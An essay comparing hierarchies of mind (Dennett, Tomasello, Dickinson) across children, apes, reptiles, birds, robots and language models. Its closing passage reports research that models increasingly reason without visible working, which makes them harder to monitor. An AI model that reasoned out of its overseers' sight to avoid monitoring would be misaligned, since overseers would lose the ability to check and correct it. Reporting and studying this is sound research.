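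Hamann, Warneken and colleagues (2011) studied how partners divide what they have earned in *Collaboration encourages equal sharing in children but not in chimpanzees*. Two children pulled on a rope together to bring a board within reach. The board had two marbles at each end, but one rolled across on the way, so one child got three and the other got one. In a control condition, the children walked in and found the marbles already within reach, three at one end and one at the other. Two- and three-year-olds evened out the marbles more often when they had pulled together.

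The lucky child may simply have been giving back a marble that had started at the other end, or rewarding hard work. A second experiment, with 144 children, tested these explanations by starting with all the marbles in one bunch and adding a condition in which each child pulled a separate rope. Three-year-olds still shared most often after pulling together, but two-year-olds shared about as often in every condition. In a third experiment, three-year-olds knew they would play only once, so they had no need to keep their partner happy for the next round. Nine of 12 pairs ended up with equal shares after working together, compared with 3 of 12 after working side by side.

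Hamann and colleagues gave 12 chimpanzees a similar task with grapes. As two chimpanzees pulled a platform toward them, one grape fell onto a see-saw, and the luckier chimpanzee could tip it either way. In the first experiment, the luckier one never tipped the grape to its partner, though the partner often took it anyway. When the partner couldn't reach the see-saw, the luckier one took the grape 98% of the time. When the luckier one couldn't get the grape, it sent the grape to its partner in only 17% of trials. Working together made no difference in any of the three experiments.

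These results are better evidence that chimpanzees are stingy with food than that collaboration doesn't matter to them. If they almost never give food away, an effect of collaboration would be hard to detect, especially with only 12 animals. Also, the children were sharing marbles, which may be easier to give up than food. *Empirical challenges from the comparative and developmental literature*, a review of evidence against Tomasello's theory, adds that apes rarely give food away in any setting and mostly share it passively. But even passive sharing was rare in the first experiment, where the lucky chimpanzees willingly let their partner take the grape in only 4% of cases.

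For the second test, Kachel, Svetlova and Tomasello (2019), in *Three- and 5-year-old children’s understanding of how to dissolve a joint commitment*, had 144 children agree to collect beads with a puppet. Most of the beads were in containers that took two players to empty. Partway through, the puppet left in one of three ways, each tested with 24 three-year-olds and 24 five-year-olds.

| How the puppet left | 3-year-olds who protested | 5-year-olds who protested |
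|---|---|---|
| Without a word | 83% | 42% |
| Saying it had forgotten something and had to go | 38% | 17% |
| Giving the same reason, asking permission and getting it | 8% | 8% |

The children lost their partner in every case, so frustration alone can't explain the differences. Kachel and colleagues conclude that children understand that partners can end a commitment by agreement. However, the study excluded two three-year-olds and four five-year-olds who didn't give the puppet permission. If we count these children as protesting, the last row rises to 15% and 21%, and five-year-olds object to a request about as often as to an announcement. Children still seem to protest much more when the partner leaves without a word, but perhaps they mainly want an explanation.

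Only two of the protests in this experiment used normative language, and most were more like "But I can't do it alone". An earlier experiment by the same team, *Three-Year-Olds' Reactions to a Partner's Failure to Perform Her Role*, found clearer signs of obligation among 144 three-year-olds playing in pairs. They protested in normative terms when their partner deliberately stopped cooperating, but taught her if she didn't know how to play and blamed the apparatus if it broke.

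Two-year-olds don't seem to feel bound in this way. Kachel and colleagues describe a study in which an adult lured children away from a game they had agreed to play with someone else. The two-year-olds left right away. Three-year-olds often hesitated first, and some handed over the tool they had been using or apologised.

### Enforcing the rules of a game

A group's norms also apply to people who never made an agreement with you. Rakoczy, Warneken and Tomasello (2008), in *The Sources of Normativity*, tested whether children would hold a newcomer to the rules of a game they had just learned. In one game, called "daxing", a player used a bat to push a block across a board and into a gutter. The adult who taught the game also tipped the board so the block slid in, but treated this as a mistake. A puppet named Max then said he was going to dax, and tipped the board. In the control condition,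 the adult presented both actions as equally good and didn't name a game. Max said only that he was going to show the child something.

The researchers tested 24 two-year-olds and 24 three-year-olds. The three-year-olds often told Max that it didn't go like that, but they said this much less often when his action wasn't a mistake. The two-year-olds also objected more to mistakes, but usually with simple commands such as "Take the stick!"

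In a second experiment, another 24 three-year-olds all learned a game with building blocks. Max then said either that he would dax or that he would rather build, and built something with the blocks. The children protested far more if he had said he would dax. They evidently objected to Max breaking the rules of a game he claimed to be playing, not to building itself. Two-year-olds showed a similar pattern in a simpler version, again without normative language.

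Rakoczy and Schmidt (2013) call this understanding of norms "agent-neutral", because children apply the rule to whoever is playing. How they apply it may still depend on whose norm it is. Schmidt, Rakoczy and Tomasello (2012) found that three-year-olds protested more when a member of their own group broke a game's rules than when an outsider did, but objected equally to harm by either.

*Developing an understanding of social norms and games* objects that the rules that define a game aren't social norms. As Medical Xpress (2012) explains, if you move a pawn backward, you aren't playing chess. A child who corrects Max may therefore be telling him what "daxing" means, as she might correct someone who called a cat a dog, without thinking that he owes anyone anything. This seems right, so the game experiments are weak evidence that children have a sense of obligation. They are better evidence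 that children apply a shared standard to others even when they have nothing to gain by it.

The experiments also don't clearly separate Tomasello's two steps. In his timetable, as summarised by Moll, Nichols and Mackey (2020), joint intentionality begins at nine months and collective intentionality at three years, when children start to put "we" above "me". But the obligations of joint commitment also seem to appear at around three. Tomasello himself says he has no evidence that people must play roles in small partnerships before they can play them in institutions.

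### Chimpanzee hunts

Chimpanzees in the Taï Forest of Ivory Coast appear to hunt monkeys as a team. Christophe Boesch, who has studied them for many years, describes drivers that push the monkeys in one direction, blockers that keep them from scattering, chasers, and ambushers that wait ahead. In a commentary on the 2005 paper by Tomasello and colleagues, he reported that chimpanzees performed these roles in 77% of 274 group hunts.

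Tomasello thinks that each chimpanzee is trying to catch the monkey for itself and goes wherever its chances are best, given where the others are. Boesch replies that drivers make only 1% of the captures and get about a third as much meat as the captors. If they cared only about their own chances, they should wait on the ground, where followers make 81% of the captures.

Newer data from Taï help explain why a selfish chimpanzee might join in anyway. *Reward of labor coordination and hunting success in wild chimpanzees* (Samuni, Preis and colleagues, 2018) describes 143 observed hunts by two groups. Chimpanzees hunting with others succeeded 61% of the time, compared with 16% for those hunting alone. Among adults that begged for meat afterwards, 97% of hunters got some, compared with 70% of bystanders, although the hunters didn't beg for longer or harass the meat's owner more.

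Samuni and colleagues reasonably call this cooperation, since hunting together increases success and hunters get more of the benefit. But that benefit also means a chimpanzee can gain by joining a hunt even if it is unlikely to make the catch, so we don't need a joint goal to explain why it joins. It would be more informative to know how hunters treat a chimpanzee that shirks. Tomasello says that in experiments, chimpanzees basically never protest when a partner fails to cooperate.

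Chimpanzees don't seem to make agreements beforehand either. *The coordination of attention and action in great apes and humans* (Tomasello, 2022) describes an experiment in which two chimpanzees each had some raisins but could abandon them to get bananas together. Usually one set off and the other followed. When a barrier made it hard to see each other, they succeeded less often, but they never called or gestured before leaving their raisins. Children in the same situation often communicated first.

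### Do apes have commitments and norms?

One of Tomasello's main reasons for denying that apes form joint goals is a 2006 experiment in which an adult suddenly stopped playing. Human infants of 18 months tried to bring the adult back by pointing or beckoning, and chimpanzees never did. But the experiment tested only three chimpanzees, aged 33 to 51 months.

Heesen, Bangerter and colleagues (2025), in *Potential evidence of reengagement attempts following interruptions of a triadic social game*, tried again with 13 older bonobos, 5 adult chimpanzees and 5 infant bonobos. Each ape played tug-of-war against a human with a garden hose until the human let go and stood still. On the first trial, more than 60% of the adult apes signalled to the human, but none of the infants did. The chimpanzees in the earlier experiment may have been too young.

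Apes also signal to each other when they start and end joint activities. *Assessing joint commitment as a process in great apes* reports that bonobos and chimpanzees consistently exchanged looks or gestures before grooming or playing, and again before leaving. *Evidence of joint commitment in great apes' natural joint actions* describes an experiment in which researchers interrupted bonobos during grooming. Some signalled to their partner before stopping, especially if the partner outranked them or wasn't a close companion. People are likewise often more careful about leaving a conversation with their boss than one with a good friend.

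Tomasello replies that a bonobo that tries to restart an activity may be acting on a preference for continuing rather than a commitment. The tug-of-war experiment can't rule this out, because it had no comparison in which the ape and the human played separately. A study of children did include such a comparison, and three-year-olds tried harder to bring back an adult who had agreed to play than one who had simply joined in. But a preference could also explain the beckoning of 18-month-olds, which Tomasello takes as evidence of a joint goal. In a follow-up, infants beckoned even when they could do the task alone, but they may just have liked company.

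The philosopher Kristin Andrews argues that animals can have norms without being able to state a rule or think about it. On her account of "naïve normativity", an animal has norms if it can tell its own group from outsiders, learn the group's ways from others, and be sensitive to whether behaviour is appropriate. A 2015 study by Claudia Rudolf von Rohr and colleagues offers some evidence of this sensitivity in chimpanzees. The chimpanzees watched videos of strangers attacking an infant for far longer than videos of fights between adult males or of a monkey hunt. However, they didn't generally seem more agitated, so they may have found the attacks surprising without disapproving of them.

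Whether apes have norms depends partly on how a norm is defined. *Cooperation, cognition and the elusive role of joint agency* observes that philosophers look for a sharp line between joint and individual agency, whereas evolution tends to cross such lines messily. Apes may well have norms if a norm is any pattern that a group maintains by reacting to deviations. The evidence is much thinner if the offender must also accept the criticism as fair, as Tomasello's account requires.

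Another reply, in the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, is that if apes had joint and collective agency, conventions and norms, it would be unclear why they haven't developed cultures like ours. This is a reasonable challenge to anyone who thinks apes have all of these, but it has less force against someone who credits them only with joint commitments, because Tomasello thinks early humans had joint agency long before they had modern cultural groups.

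Another objection is that much of the evidence about humans comes from Western, industrialised societies. In 2015, Marie Schäfer and colleagues compared how children in three societies divided what they had earned together. German children shared in proportion to how much each had contributed. Children from an African pastoralist society in which elders have authority ignored contributions. Children from a more egalitarian African society with a hunter-gatherer tradition shared more equally. So Hamann and colleagues' three-year-olds may not have been following a universal standard of fairness.

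Tomasello can accept this, because his theory requires only that people everywhere hold one another to norms, which can differ between societies. In 2022, Patricia Kanngiesser and colleagues studied whether children enforce rules, testing 376 children aged five to eight from eight societies. In every society, children often stepped in when another child seemed to be breaking the rules of a sorting game, though how often and in what way varied. This is good evidence that enforcing rules is widespread among children of that age, but it doesn't show that the ability appears at age three everywhere.

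### Obligations and thinking tools

Dennett also puts creatures that depend on others at the top of his hierarchy. These Gregorian creatures think with tools that others have made, above all words, whereas socially normative agents hold themselves to standards that they share with others. Neither definition includes the other's requirement, so an agent could in principle fit only one.

Chimpanzees that have learned numerals may be a modest example of animals using symbols invented by people without feeling bound by social norms. In the 1990s, Sarah Boysen and Gary Berntson let chimpanzees point at one of two amounts of sweets, then gave that amount to another chimpanzee and the remaining amount to the one that had pointed. The chimpanzees kept pointing at the larger amount, even though they would have got more by pointing at the smaller. When numerals replaced the sweets, they chose the smaller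 amount much more often. They used the numerals to get more than their partner, and nothing suggests that they felt any obligation to share.

Tomasello's early humans could be an example of the reverse. He thinks human communication began with pointing and pantomime, so two hunters might have agreed by gesture to surround an animal, and one might have resented the other for running off. They would have had obligations before they had words to think with. But they may have had spears made by someone else, and if those count as Gregorian tools, the hunters had already started toward Dennett's top floor.

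In another commentary on the 2005 paper, the linguist Derek Bickerton suggests that language came first. He argues that using single words requires little more sharing of intentions than apes can manage, and that language and shared intentions then improved each other. If he is right, thinking tools may have existed before obligations did.

In people today, obligations and thinking tools support each other. Adults teach children how something "should" be done. According to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science, this helps tools and symbols become more complex over generations. Norms also make words more useful. In the example of the hungry creature with eight possible actions, a liar could kill the creature by recommending the wrong action, so it would be much safer asking for advice in a group that punishes lying.

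## Do the hierarchies agree about the same animals?

The hierarchies agree only roughly about where animals belong. Dennett's list of Popperian creatures is broad enough to include a lizard, a rat, a crow and a chimpanzee. Tomasello divides the same four animals among three stages, if we put the crow with the rat. Dickinson's test can't settle the disagreement, because the rat is the only one of the four with a well-established result.

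| Animal | Dennett's tower | Outcome devaluation test | Tomasello's sequence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lizard | Popperian in Dennett's broad sense, since stored information can screen out a bad move. On a stricter definition, Skinnerian, since reptiles learn from rewards | No test known | Goal-directed agent: it chases a cricket and corrects its course, apparently considering one action at a time |
| Rat | Popperian: its place cells trace out both routes in a maze before it chooses | Passes in many experiments, but can fail once the action has become a habit | Intentional agent: it seems to compare routes before acting |
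| Crow | Popperian: three of four crows picked the right tool for a later task | Not established | Outside the sequence, but Tomasello credits crows with executive control like that of mammals |
| Chimpanzee | Popperian: if one tube is empty, it picks the other without looking. Not Gregorian, unless people teach it symbols | Not established | Rational agent: it looks for information when it is unsure |

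"Not established" doesn't mean the animal failed. Chimpanzees may well pass, since marmosets have done well on the companion test with free juice.

No one seems to have published a devaluation test on reptiles. *Evidence for sentience in reptiles* (Miller, 2025) reviews many experiments on reptile learning and mentions none. But reptiles have shown the kinds of learning that such a test uses. Many learn actions that bring food, and garter snakes avoid prey that has made them ill. A researcher could train a bearded dragon to push one panel for crickets and another for mealworms, let it fill up on crickets, and see which panel it pushes when neither brings food.

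Reptiles' small appetites may be part of the obstacle. Boehly (2025) reports in *The evolution of executive functions in Archosauria* that mammals and birds eat around 30 times as much as reptiles of the same body mass. A lizard therefore can't earn many food rewards in a day, so training it takes a long time.

### Two meanings of "goal-directed"

Tomasello considers a lizard chasing a cricket goal-directed because it corrects its course by feedback. Spinuzzi (2023) notes in a blog post that Tomasello considers such feedback control the only possible model for flexible, intelligent action. Dickinson instead asks whether the animal acts because it knows what outcome its action will bring and currently wants that outcome.

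A rat may be goal-directed in Tomasello's sense but not in Dickinson's. Suppose it presses a lever from habit, for pellets that now disgust it. If someone moves the lever a little to the left, the rat will presumably reach further left. It is using feedback to steer its paw, so the reach could count as goal-directed for Tomasello. The pressing wouldn't count for Dickinson, because the rat no longer wants the pellets.

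Dickinson also requires more than responding to a current need. The nematode *C. elegans* approaches some food smells when hungry and often ignores them when full. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* explains that hunger signals act directly on the worm's sensory neurons. A full worm can therefore ignore the smell without knowing that approaching it leads to food. Whether the worm crosses a copper barrier, which it dislikes, also depends on how strong the food smell is relative to the copper. Tomasello says this worm has no goals, so even the lowest of his agents must do more than weigh one stimulus against another.

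Dickinson's criterion comes closest to intentional agency in Tomasello's scheme, because an intentional agent considers what an action would lead to before choosing it. But a rat with one lever can pass the devaluation test by considering only one action. It knows that pressing brings pellets, and it no longer wants pellets, so it doesn't press. That is a go/no-go decision that depends on knowing the outcome. Even a rat choosing between a lever and a chain could be making two such decisions in a row. It would then be goal-directed in Dickinson's sense without ever comparing plans, which would put it between Tomasello's lizard and his squirrel.

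The difference matters most for lizards, which are the standard example of goal-directed animals under Tomasello's definition. Boehly defines goal-oriented behaviour much as Dickinson does, by its sensitivity to the outcome's current value, and nobody knows whether lizards meet that definition.

### How flexible are reptiles?

If lizards make either/or decisions, Tomasello would have to move intentional agency back before the first mammals, or accept that it also evolved among reptiles. Much of the evidence that reptiles learn flexibly comes from reversal experiments, in which an animal learns that food is on the left, then the experimenter moves it to the right, and later back again. Some animals adjust faster with each reversal. Miller lists eight kinds of reptile that do so in spatial tasks, including green iguanas, monitor lizards and banded geckos, and knows of no study in which a reptile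 failed to improve. However, only a few studies have tested reptiles this way.

A simple rule could explain the improvement. An animal that learns to return to the same side after finding food, and to switch sides after finding none, will make only one mistake per reversal. It doesn't have to imagine what either side would bring. So the reversals show that reptiles aren't rigid, which Tomasello already accepts, but not whether they compare options.

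In *Learnin' lizards*, Milius reports on a study of flexible behaviour in *Anolis* lizards. The behavioural ecologist Alex Kacelnik thought lizards might prove as flexible as other animals, but he considered these results "nowhere near what we know in birds and mammals".

Ratsnakes may be a harder case for Tomasello. In an experiment that Miller describes, they learned not to try openings that were too small for them. When they were fatter from a recent meal, they avoided larger openings too. They seem to have taken their own size into account and rejected a move that would fail, but they may simply have been reluctant to squeeze through anything on a full stomach. Even if they did take their size into account, rejecting one move is still a go/no-go decision.

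Boehly compared American alligators with several kinds of bird. Alligators did as well as emus and chickens at choosing between two visible things of different value. They were choosing between two options, but the better one may just have attracted them more strongly. Alligators had a less robust visual memory than the birds and were more easily distracted from what they remembered. The work involved only six alligators, and alligators are more closely related to birds than to lizards.

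One of Boehly's results raises a problem for a common way of testing Tomasello's stages. Alligators were better at overriding an impulse when they had to remember a target than when they could see it. Babies who bang into a glass barrier in front of a toy can also see what they want. If seeing the reward makes an animal worse at holding back, its failure in such a test is poor evidence that it has only one action in mind.

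Toads provide another possible sign that some vertebrates lack knowledge of outcomes. Rats seem to expect a particular reward. In an early maze experiment, rats used to bran mash made more errors when they found sunflower seeds instead. Muzio, Pistone Creydt and colleagues (2011), in *Incentive or Habit Learning in Amphibians?*, looked for a similar reaction in toads, which had one trial a day in a runway leading to a pool. For 12 days, seven toads found pure water there, which they absorbed through their skin. After that, they found a salt solution that left their weight about the same. The toads adjusted gradually to the new reward. They did not become slower than toads that had only ever had the salt solution, which might have happened if the change had disappointed them.

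Muzio and colleagues think toads learn by habit, though they allow that a different procedure might reveal an expectation. Researchers have also failed to find this kind of disappointment in turtles and goldfish, and the results from pigeons and starlings are mixed. This pattern would fit a sequence in which mammals moved ahead of other vertebrates, but a toad might know that running leads to water and still not be upset when the water gets worse. A devaluation test would be fairer because it doesn't require the animal to be disappointed.

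### Crows, jays and rats

Birds in the crow family do several things that look like planning. *Dimensions of corvid consciousness* describes experiments in which they gave up an immediate reward for a better one up to several minutes later. They waited for better food but not for more of the same food. When an exchange was risky, they stuck to one strategy whatever the odds. An animal that compared all kinds of outcome would probably have waited for a larger amount too. These birds may compare only some kinds of outcome, which is hard to express as a single rank.

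The crows that chose a tool for a later task are better evidence of planning, but their choices also have a simpler explanation. If a crow has learned which tool works on which apparatus, seeing an apparatus could make the matching tool more attractive. The crow would then pick the right tool without thinking about the later task.

Scrub jays, which belong to the crow family, come close to passing a devaluation test when they don't go back for hidden worms that will have spoiled. The jay may work out that the worms must have gone bad, but if it had already dug up rotten worms after a similar wait, it could have learned that old worm sites aren't worth visiting. To rule this out, an experimenter would have to make the worms undesirable in a way the jay had never met at a hiding place, for example by letting it eat worms until it no longer wanted them.

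Rats pose a different problem for Tomasello, because they seem to notice when they are unsure. They tend to decline hard problems in opt-out tests, and if they do this by monitoring their own decisions, the reflective tier is much older than the great apes. But they may only have learned which problems rarely lead to a reward. For example, a rat that has to judge whether a tone was short or long could learn to decline tones of medium length.

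We could test between the two explanations by comparing a rat's accuracy on tones of exactly the same length. A rat that knows when it is unsure should be right more often when it chose to answer than when it had no choice. This result wouldn't be decisive, because the same tone may seem longer on one occasion than on another, and the rat could have learned to decline whenever a tone *seems* medium-length. The apes' searches are stronger evidence because apes look for missing information without hundreds of trials to learn what gets rewarded.

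### More than one route

Crows are a useful test of Tomasello's order because birds are more closely related to lizards than to mammals. Yet Güntürkün (2024) writes in *Why birds are smart* that several groups of birds perform about as well as great apes on a range of cognitive tasks, although their brains are much smaller and built very differently.

One explanation is that birds and mammals both needed more food. In *Thought for food*, Osvath, Němec and colleagues (2024) point out that mammals and dinosaurs, the ancestors of birds, became warm-blooded independently. These changes came with a 20-fold increase in neurons and with new brain structures that do similar jobs in the two lineages. Osvath and colleagues propose that the bigger brains helped warm-blooded animals find enough to eat.

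This doesn't refute Tomasello, whose typology describes creatures ancestral to humans. An ability can have arisen in early mammals without being unique to mammals. *What Behavioral Abilities Emerged at Key Milestones in Human Brain Evolution?* makes this point about its own hypotheses and sets out the evidence needed to show that an ability arose in early mammals. Many different mammals should have the ability, and it should have been useful to early ones. Other lineages should either lack it or produce it through different brain mechanisms. Birds seem to meet this last condition, since their executive control depends on structures that evolved separately. The evidence is weakest for reptiles, because no one has shown that they lack the ability.

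But Tomasello also claims that each tier of control supervises the one below it. If so, no animal should have a reflective tier without an executive tier. A crow that could recheck its beliefs but couldn't compare two actions would be a counterexample, but none of the animals in the table looks like one. Rats seem to compare options, so a rat that also monitored its uncertainty would show only that Tomasello had dated the reflective tier too late.

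Birds might even strengthen Tomasello's case. If the common ancestor of birds and mammals made only go/no-go decisions, as he thinks lizards do, then the two lineages separately added either/or control to the same foundation, and the order of the stages is less likely to be an accident of our own ancestry. The argument fails if that ancestor already had executive control.

### Reviews of Tomasello's book

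In *Вверх по ступеням агентности* ("Up the Staircase of Agency"), a review in a Russian ethnographic journal, Kozintsev (2024) calls Tomasello's sequence a modern *scala naturae*, or ladder of nature, that leads to humans instead of God. He thinks such a ladder is defensible where side branches left our ancestral line one after another and have survived with little change. Chimpanzees and humans have had equally long to evolve since their lineages split, but Kozintsev argues that chimpanzees have changed far less. The primatologist Richard Wrangham even placed our common ancestor in the same genus as living chimpanzees.

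That defence is stronger for chimpanzees than for lizards, though Moll's objection about the fossil evidence applies to both. Miller notes that the lineages of snakes and lizards separated about as long ago as those of humans and the platypus. After that much time, it is risky to let one or two lizard species represent the first land vertebrates, or even the other reptiles.

Kozintsev mainly criticizes the gaps between Tomasello's stages. The model animals are separated by enormous stretches of time, which alone could make gradual change look like a series of jumps. Kozintsev asks where fish, amphibians, lemurs and monkeys belong, and says Tomasello admits that there are no answers yet. Until there are, Kozintsev considers the stages an elegant scheme whose breaks need more evidence. He thinks only the arrival of language is a break beyond doubt.

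Other reviewers have been more interested in the human end of the sequence. Kling, in *Cooperation Requires Large Brains*, quotes Tomasello's claim that human agency depends on our ability and inclination to form joint goals. emptywheel, who is interested in where rights come from, found that videos of squirrels at least partly supported the idea of an executive tier, but worried that inferring mental processes from behaviour encourages people to see human traits in animals. A reader who had kept iguanas, a gecko and a bearded dragon replied that lizards also seemed to have an executive tier, and suggested goldfish as a better example of an animal without one.

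## Where do AI systems fall on Dennett's tower?

Dennett's tower is in one respect easier to apply to AI systems than to animals, because engineers know how they trained a system and whether they gave it a way to look ahead, while researchers have to infer how a crow came to choose a tool. Judged by these mechanisms, AI systems often have the abilities of one floor without those of the floor below. Language models even start by learning from human text, which is a product of the top floor.

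### Robots that skip a floor

In *Experiments in Artificial Culture*, Winfield and Blackmore (2021) sorted four kinds of robot by Dennett's levels. The simplest were Copybots, small two-wheeled robots that watched one another through a camera and copied the movements they saw. The researchers first gave them short "dances", such as driving in a triangle. In one run, a robot copied the triangle badly and produced an angular figure of eight. The next few copies happened to be accurate, so the figure of eight became dominant. A second group of Copybots could also learn by reinforcement.

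The third kind had a "consequence engine", a simulator containing a model of the robot and its surroundings. Every half second, it typically generated about 30 possible next actions and simulated each one 10 seconds ahead. When two such robots had to pass each other, they did so smoothly four times out of five. Otherwise, both turned the same way and had to shuffle about, as people do in corridors.

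The fourth kind, the Storybot, was a proposal. It would simulate an action, such as turning left into a wall, and describe it aloud to another robot, which would run the same sequence in its own simulator.

| Robot | Darwinian | Skinnerian | Popperian | Gregorian |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic Copybots | Yes | No | No | No |
| Copybots with reinforcement learning | Yes | Yes | No | No |
| Robots with a consequence engine | Yes | No | Yes | No |
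| Storybots | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |

Winfield and Blackmore count every robot as Darwinian because its designers selected it from many possible designs. Copybots learn from one another, as Gregorian creatures do, but they aren't Gregorian because they have no internal model for evaluating what they copy. The robots with a consequence engine have no reinforcement learning, so they aren't Skinnerian.

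The Darwinian column is the least convincing, because designers have foresight and Dennett's bottom floor is supposed to involve none. The dances are better candidates than the robots, since the dances varied as they spread and became easier to copy.

The gap in the Skinnerian column matters more because it conflicts with an earlier blog post, *Walterian Creatures* (2007), in which Winfield described each floor of the tower as a subset of the one below, so that every Popperian creature would also be Skinnerian. The robots with a consequence engine reject bad moves before making them, but they can't learn from reward. Winfield and Blackmore leave open whether robot intelligence has to go up floor by floor, but their own robots seem to show that it can reach the Popperian floor without the Skinnerian one.

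A defender of nesting could reply that programmers wrote the simulator, so the robots' knowledge came from creatures that had learned it. That is true, but Dennett allows an animal's inner environment to contain innate information, and it's hard to see why installed information should count for less. Every Popperian animal may also be able to learn from rewards, but testing actions internally doesn't seem to require that ability in principle.

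### Selection and instruction in training

*Open Questions about Time and Self-reference in Living Systems* (2025) pairs Dennett's floors with mutation, reinforcement learning, predictive models and learning from culture. The first two pairings work well for machines. In evolutionary search, a program produces many variants of a design, scores them, and alters the best ones to make the next generation. An engineer could use this method to find a good shape for an aerial without understanding why that shape works.

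Reinforcement learning follows the law of effect. Suppose a language model tries a maths problem eight times and gets it right twice. The algorithm then makes answers like those two more likely. Earlier training determines what the model tries, so the attempts are far from blind, but the algorithm has nothing to reward if the model never produces a right answer.

Pretraining is harder to place. To reduce the model's error in predicting text, an algorithm works out how the error would change if each weight changed slightly, then moves every weight in the direction that lowers it:

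*w* ← *w* − *η* ∂*L*/∂*w*

Here *w* is a weight, *L* is the error, and *η* sets the size of the step. The slope ∂*L*/∂*w* is how fast the error rises as the weight increases. Suppose the error is (*w* − 3)², which is smallest when *w* is 3, and the weight starts at 0. The slope there is −6, so with *η* at 0.1 the weight moves to 0.6. The slope at 0.6 is −4.8, so the weight then moves to 1.08. The algorithm never produces a rival version of the weight and discards it.

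An evolutionary search would try random changes instead, and about half of the very small ones would increase the error. This handicap is small with one weight but grows with the number of weights. With a million, a small random step that happens to help would, on average, reduce the error only about 0.08% as much as a step of the same length straight down the slope.

Pretraining looks more like what Godfrey-Smith calls "instructive" learning than like selection. The correct word shows which way to change the weights, whereas selection only shows which variants did better. *Induction, Popper, and machine learning* (2021) argues instead that all search algorithms, and AI in general, work by variation and selection. One of its examples, an algorithm that solves logic problems by going through possible combinations of true and false, does generate candidates and reject them. Pretraining does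 so only if "generate" is used as loosely as it had to be for the child who was told once about the hot stove.

*Evolutions Building Evolutions*, a forum essay inspired by Dennett, gives a different example: a pair of networks in which one produces, say, fake photographs and the other classifies photographs as real or fake. The pair resembles a generator and a tester, but the second network's judgements also serve as instructions, because the training algorithm uses them to calculate how to adjust the first network's weights. The essay's more general idea, that earlier searches build later ones, holds up better. Developers often try many small models with different settings and keep the settings that work, so there is plenty of selection around pretraining even if there is little inside it.

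Pretraining also resembles classical conditioning in that the model learns which words tend to follow which, and its guess has no effect on which word comes next. On Godfrey-Smith's version of the tower, that would make a newly pretrained model roughly a Humean creature, though the patterns it learns are much richer than the link between a bell and a meal.

### Starting with the top floor

Those patterns come from human writing, which contains arithmetic, legal arguments and advice on how to check one's work. Dennett distinguishes Gregorian creatures by these mind tools, which come last in his tower. But a language model gets them before it has learned from the results of any of its own actions. *Agentic Large Language Models, a survey* (Plaat, van Duijn and colleagues, 2025) describes a typical sequence in which developers first pretrain a model on text, then train it on examples of good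 answers, and only then use reinforcement learning.

The literary scholar Ted Underwood makes a similar point about the history of the field. Researchers began with models that learned to imitate vast collections of text and images, rather than first discovering a general core of intelligence and then adding particular skills.

Language models could put some of these tools to use quite early, which partly answers the objection that pretraining supplies tools without the ability to use them. In 2022 researchers got language models to solve maths problems in steps by putting a few worked examples in the prompt. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) compares this to the way children learn at school to break a problem down and show how they reached the answer. Large-scale training in reasoning came later. In *An Alien Mind*, Pachocki (2026) writes that OpenAI first saw results in mid-2023 that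 made it confident it could scale up the training that lets pretrained models form their own chains of thought.

So an individual can apparently have top-floor tools without climbing the lower floors. This counts against the tower much more as a ranking of individuals than as a history of how minds arose, since someone had to invent arithmetic before a language model could learn it from text. The copiers in Rogers's model depended on other learners in the same way.

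Part of Godfrey-Smith's order also holds despite the reversal. He puts learning by association below learning from rewards, and language models go through something like those two stages in that order. But the associations they learn already contain the results of thousands of years of human trial and error.

### Is a model with fixed weights still Skinnerian?

A deployed model can pick up a task from examples in its prompt, but Plaat and colleagues point out that this doesn't change its weights. If a Skinnerian creature is one whose lasting dispositions change with reward, a model is Skinnerian during training but not after deployment, when it keeps the dispositions it has learned but can't acquire new lasting ones.

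A model can still learn from what happens during a single task. Suppose an AI agent faces eight unlabelled buttons, one of which works, and tries them in random order without repeats. It will need 4.5 presses on average to find the right one, and can then keep pressing it. This is trial and error in Dennett's sense, with the results stored in the model's context instead of its weights. The buttons need to be unlabelled because an agent that reads an error message and works out what went wrong is doing something more sophisticated than trial and error.

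The agent loses what it has learned when the context ends. Over ten separate conversations, it would need 45 presses on average to find the same button ten times. If the surrounding software saved a note of the answer after the first conversation, the agent would need 13.5 on average. A written note is a Gregorian tool, so here a tool from the top floor of the tower makes up for a weakness on the second, Skinnerian floor.

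The deployed system can therefore be Skinnerian if we count the context and any saved notes as part of it, but not if we count only the weights. Including the context and notes seems fairer when comparing the system with an animal, since nobody would assess a rat's learning without its memory.

Developers can also train later versions on records of what agents did, so one copy's experience can reach every copy of the next version. Winfield imagined something like this in 2007, when he proposed an extra storey for artificial "Walterian creatures", named after the robot pioneer W. Grey Walter, which could download any skill that one of them had already learned. They could also redesign their own bodies by running evolution in simulation. Today's language models share skills only in a limited way, because their developers usually choose what to train the next version on.

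### Written and hidden tests

A chess program tests moves before making them by considering the likely replies, scoring the resulting positions, and rejecting moves that turn out badly. Like the robots with a consequence engine, it can do this without having learned anything if programmers wrote all its scoring rules by hand. Google DeepMind's AlphaZero learned to score positions by playing against itself, so it was Skinnerian as well as Popperian. It began with the rules and no human games, so it is hard to call Gregorian.

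A reasoning model can run its tests in words. Plaat and colleagues' survey includes Tree of Thoughts, a method that lets a language model explore branching lines of reasoning and back out of bad ones. Researchers tested it on a puzzle in which the player has to make 24 from four numbers. Given 4, 9, 10 and 13, a model might start with 13 + 10 = 23, then reject that step because 23, 4 and 9 can't make 24. It might then try 10 − 4 = 6 and 13 − 9 = 4, and multiply the results to get 24.

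This is Popperian testing done with Gregorian tools, because words provide much of the inner environment here. In Dennett's account, animals had an inner environment long before anyone had words.

Written reasoning isn't always a test, because a model may write out a justification for an answer it would have given anyway. Even when the model does check its work, the same network usually generates each step and evaluates it, so a model that has the wrong date for a battle may write down that date, check it, and accept it. An outside check can catch such mistakes. For example, an agent that writes code can run it in an isolated copy of the system first, which tests the code outside the model but still before the action that matters.

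Models can also do a good deal without writing anything down. The UK AI Security Institute's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several of the properties that let people monitor AI systems are weakening, partly because models increasingly solve hard problems with no visible reasoning. According to a Chinese news report on the findings, 凤凰网科技's *AI学会“心算”还能躲监控* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra could solve maths problems that would take a strong competition student about 40 minutes, without any written working. The limit for the models tested before it was about 6 minutes.

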